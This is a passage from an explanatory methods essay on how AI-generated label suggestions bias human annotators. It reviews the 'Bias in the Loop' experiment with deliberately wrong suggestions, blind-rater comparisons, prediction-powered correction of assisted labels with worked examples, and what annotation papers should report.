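Random suggestions can be used to measure how often people follow a model, but not which of its mistakes they catch. For that, researchers have to show suggestions they know to be wrong. *Bias in the Loop* did this with 2,784 crowd workers, who each checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on such tables. The screen presented each value as "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct.

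The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored only the other seven, of which four were wrong. Participants caught 82% of typing errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. A test that planted only typing errors would have made these raters look far more reliable than they were.

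The experiment builds on Lyberg and colleagues' account of dependent verification and tests the two hypotheses about uncorrected suggestions described at the start. The results did not support the idea that the first few suggestions shape a rater's trust, since three early errors made no meaningful difference to later answers. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no effect.

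The other hypothesis was that people make fewer corrections when correcting takes extra work. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values.

In the paper's direct comparison, accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), but in a regression that adjusts for demographics, attitudes and time spent, accuracy did not change significantly. The direct comparison is the safer guide, because the researchers assigned the requirement at random and typing can itself affect the time spent. Either way, the requirement did not make people less accurate overall. In the abstract of the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as fewer corrections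 and more accepted errors, but leave out the drop in false rejections. Where most suggestions are right, that drop could matter more than the extra missed errors.

Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Participants who had viewed AI favourably in a survey a week earlier missed more errors and were less accurate. Only 1,230 of the participants had taken that survey. Researchers also can't assign attitudes at random, so other differences between people may explain some of this result. Still, people who view AI favourably may be a poor choice for checking a model's labels.

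The study's main gap is the lack of a blind group, which the researchers acknowledge. Without one, the 31% measures how well the checking worked but not how much harm the suggestions did. A participant who accepted a value that breaks the definitions may have been anchored, or may have misunderstood the definitions and would have chosen the same value alone. One item suggests that misunderstanding was common. The suggestion for BlackBerry's emissions was correct, but participants had to know two accounting methods to see why, and only 21% accepted it, so they were clearly not approving everything the supposed AI proposed.

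### After the suggestions stop

Raters may keep labelling like the model after its suggestions stop, as some of Schulz and colleagues' medical experts may have done. To detect this, researchers can end the task with items that have no suggestions and compare the labels with those from raters who never saw suggestions.

The comparison needs the never-assisted group because raters change with practice even without suggestions. The comparison alone can't show whether raters learned something useful or picked up the model's mistakes. Changes in motivation could also affect their labels. *Bias in the Loop* cites research in which people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone.

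Such learning also limits studies in which the same people work in both conditions. If someone labels blind after a session with suggestions, the blind labels may still reflect the model's influence, which would make the difference between conditions look too small.

### Questions without a right answer

Accuracy on items where the model's suggestion is wrong has no clear meaning when a task is meant to capture genuine disagreement among raters. Researchers can instead compare each item's distribution of labels between raters who saw the suggestions and raters who didn't.

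Comparing only majority labels can miss the effect of a model's suggestions. If 60% of blind raters call a joke offensive and the model suggests "offensive", an adoption rate of 0.5 raises that share to 80%. The majority label stays the same, but the minority shrinks by half and agreement between two raters rises from 52% to 68%. Totals across a dataset can also stay the same when suggestions push different items in opposite directions, so researchers have to compare label shares item by item.

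In small groups, yes rates differ by chance even if the suggestion has no effect. When five blind and five assisted raters label an item that truly divides people evenly, the two groups' yes rates will differ by about 25 points on average. $D$ is built from pairs of different people, so these chance differences average out to zero. With more than two categories, $D$ equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two groups' label shares, averaged over items.

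The model's own spread of answers can't replace the blind group. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites earlier research which found that language models' label distributions only partly match human disagreement, and that the match varies by model.

Even if a suggestion points out something raters had missed, their labels show what they think after seeing it. Someone studying how the public reacts to jokes would need the distribution of labels from raters who saw no suggestions.

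### Correcting many assisted labels with a few blind ones

A project that can't afford blind labels for everything can still use a small sample of them to correct its totals. The method is prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed to combine a model's predictions with a few trusted labels. Assisted labels can take the place of the predictions, and blind labels the place of the trusted ones. In its simplest form, given in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the corrected average is

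$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{y}_i^{\,\text{assisted}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j^{\text{blind}} - y_j^{\text{assisted}}\right)$$

The first term is the average over the $N$ items with only assisted labels. The second uses the $n$ items with both kinds of label to measure how far off the assisted labels are on average.

Suppose assisted raters say yes to 30% of 10,000 items. On another 500 items, chosen at random, assisted raters say yes to 32% and blind raters to 24%. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 22%.

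Whether this beats using the blind labels alone depends on how closely the two kinds of label match. If assisted and blind raters both say yes to the same 20% of the 500 items, the 95% margin of error is 3.7 points for the blind labels alone and 3.6 for the corrected estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every assisted label by a weight λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the assisted labels are biased. Here the best weight is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 22.9% with a margin of 3.0 points, about as precise as using 790 blind labels alone.

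*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) cites research on why the gain depends so much on the correlation between cheap and trusted labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of trusted labels a study needs.

The blind sample can include more of the items on which the model is unsure, as long as every item has a known chance of selection above zero. Checking only the unsure items would leave the model's mistakes on items where it is confident uncorrected. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes how such methods correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection. An item with a 50% chance counts twice, and one with a 5% chance counts 20 times.

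In practice, the gains from correction can be disappointing. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on 2,361 hypotheses from 37 labelling tasks. The labels came from language models without human checking, but the same statistics apply. Mixing human and model labels without a correction produced false positives 30% to 38% of the time. The best correction brought this down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections also raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between the two kinds of error. In theory, a well-chosen λ should never do worse than the human labels alone, but researchers have to estimate λ from the same small sample.

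The correction has two further limits when applied to assisted labels. It corrects averages and other statistics but not individual labels, so it can't fix the labels in a training set. It also estimates what blind raters would have said, which helps only if blind raters are the better standard. If suggestions made raters more accurate, as evidence did for new fact-checkers, the correction would undo that improvement. In that case, the trusted labels should come from experts who worked without suggestions.

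### What a paper should report

Researchers who report agreement should first describe what raters saw before they decided, including any scores, explanations or highlighted passages, and name the model and prompt that produced them. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers list every model and prompt they tried, not just the final choice, and register their choices in advance.

The agreement figure should come from blind labels. If a paper also reports a figure for assisted raters, it should keep that figure separate and mark it clearly. For each figure, the paper should give the number of raters and items, and report raw agreement as well as kappa or alpha.

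A paper should also give:

- the share of suggestions that raters changed, next to the share that blind raters would have labelled differently, since the first figure means little without the second
- accuracy on suggestion-wrong items for blind and assisted raters, with margins of error, and whether the people who made the reference labels had seen any suggestions
- how the researchers chose the items for blind labelling, and each item's chance of selection
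- the model's score against blind labels, if the paper evaluates the model that made the suggestions
- every individual label, with an anonymous rater number, the suggestion shown (if any) and the order of the items.

The last of these costs almost nothing and lets other researchers calculate adoption rates and compare the three kinds of pairs themselves.

High blind agreement doesn't justify handing the task to a model. Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often a model's labels led to wrong conclusions. *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes the Alternative Annotator Test, which compares a model with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples. In Baumann and colleagues' analyses, even models that passed this test sometimes gave unreliable results, so researchers who rely on a model's labels should test the particular conclusion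 they draw from them.
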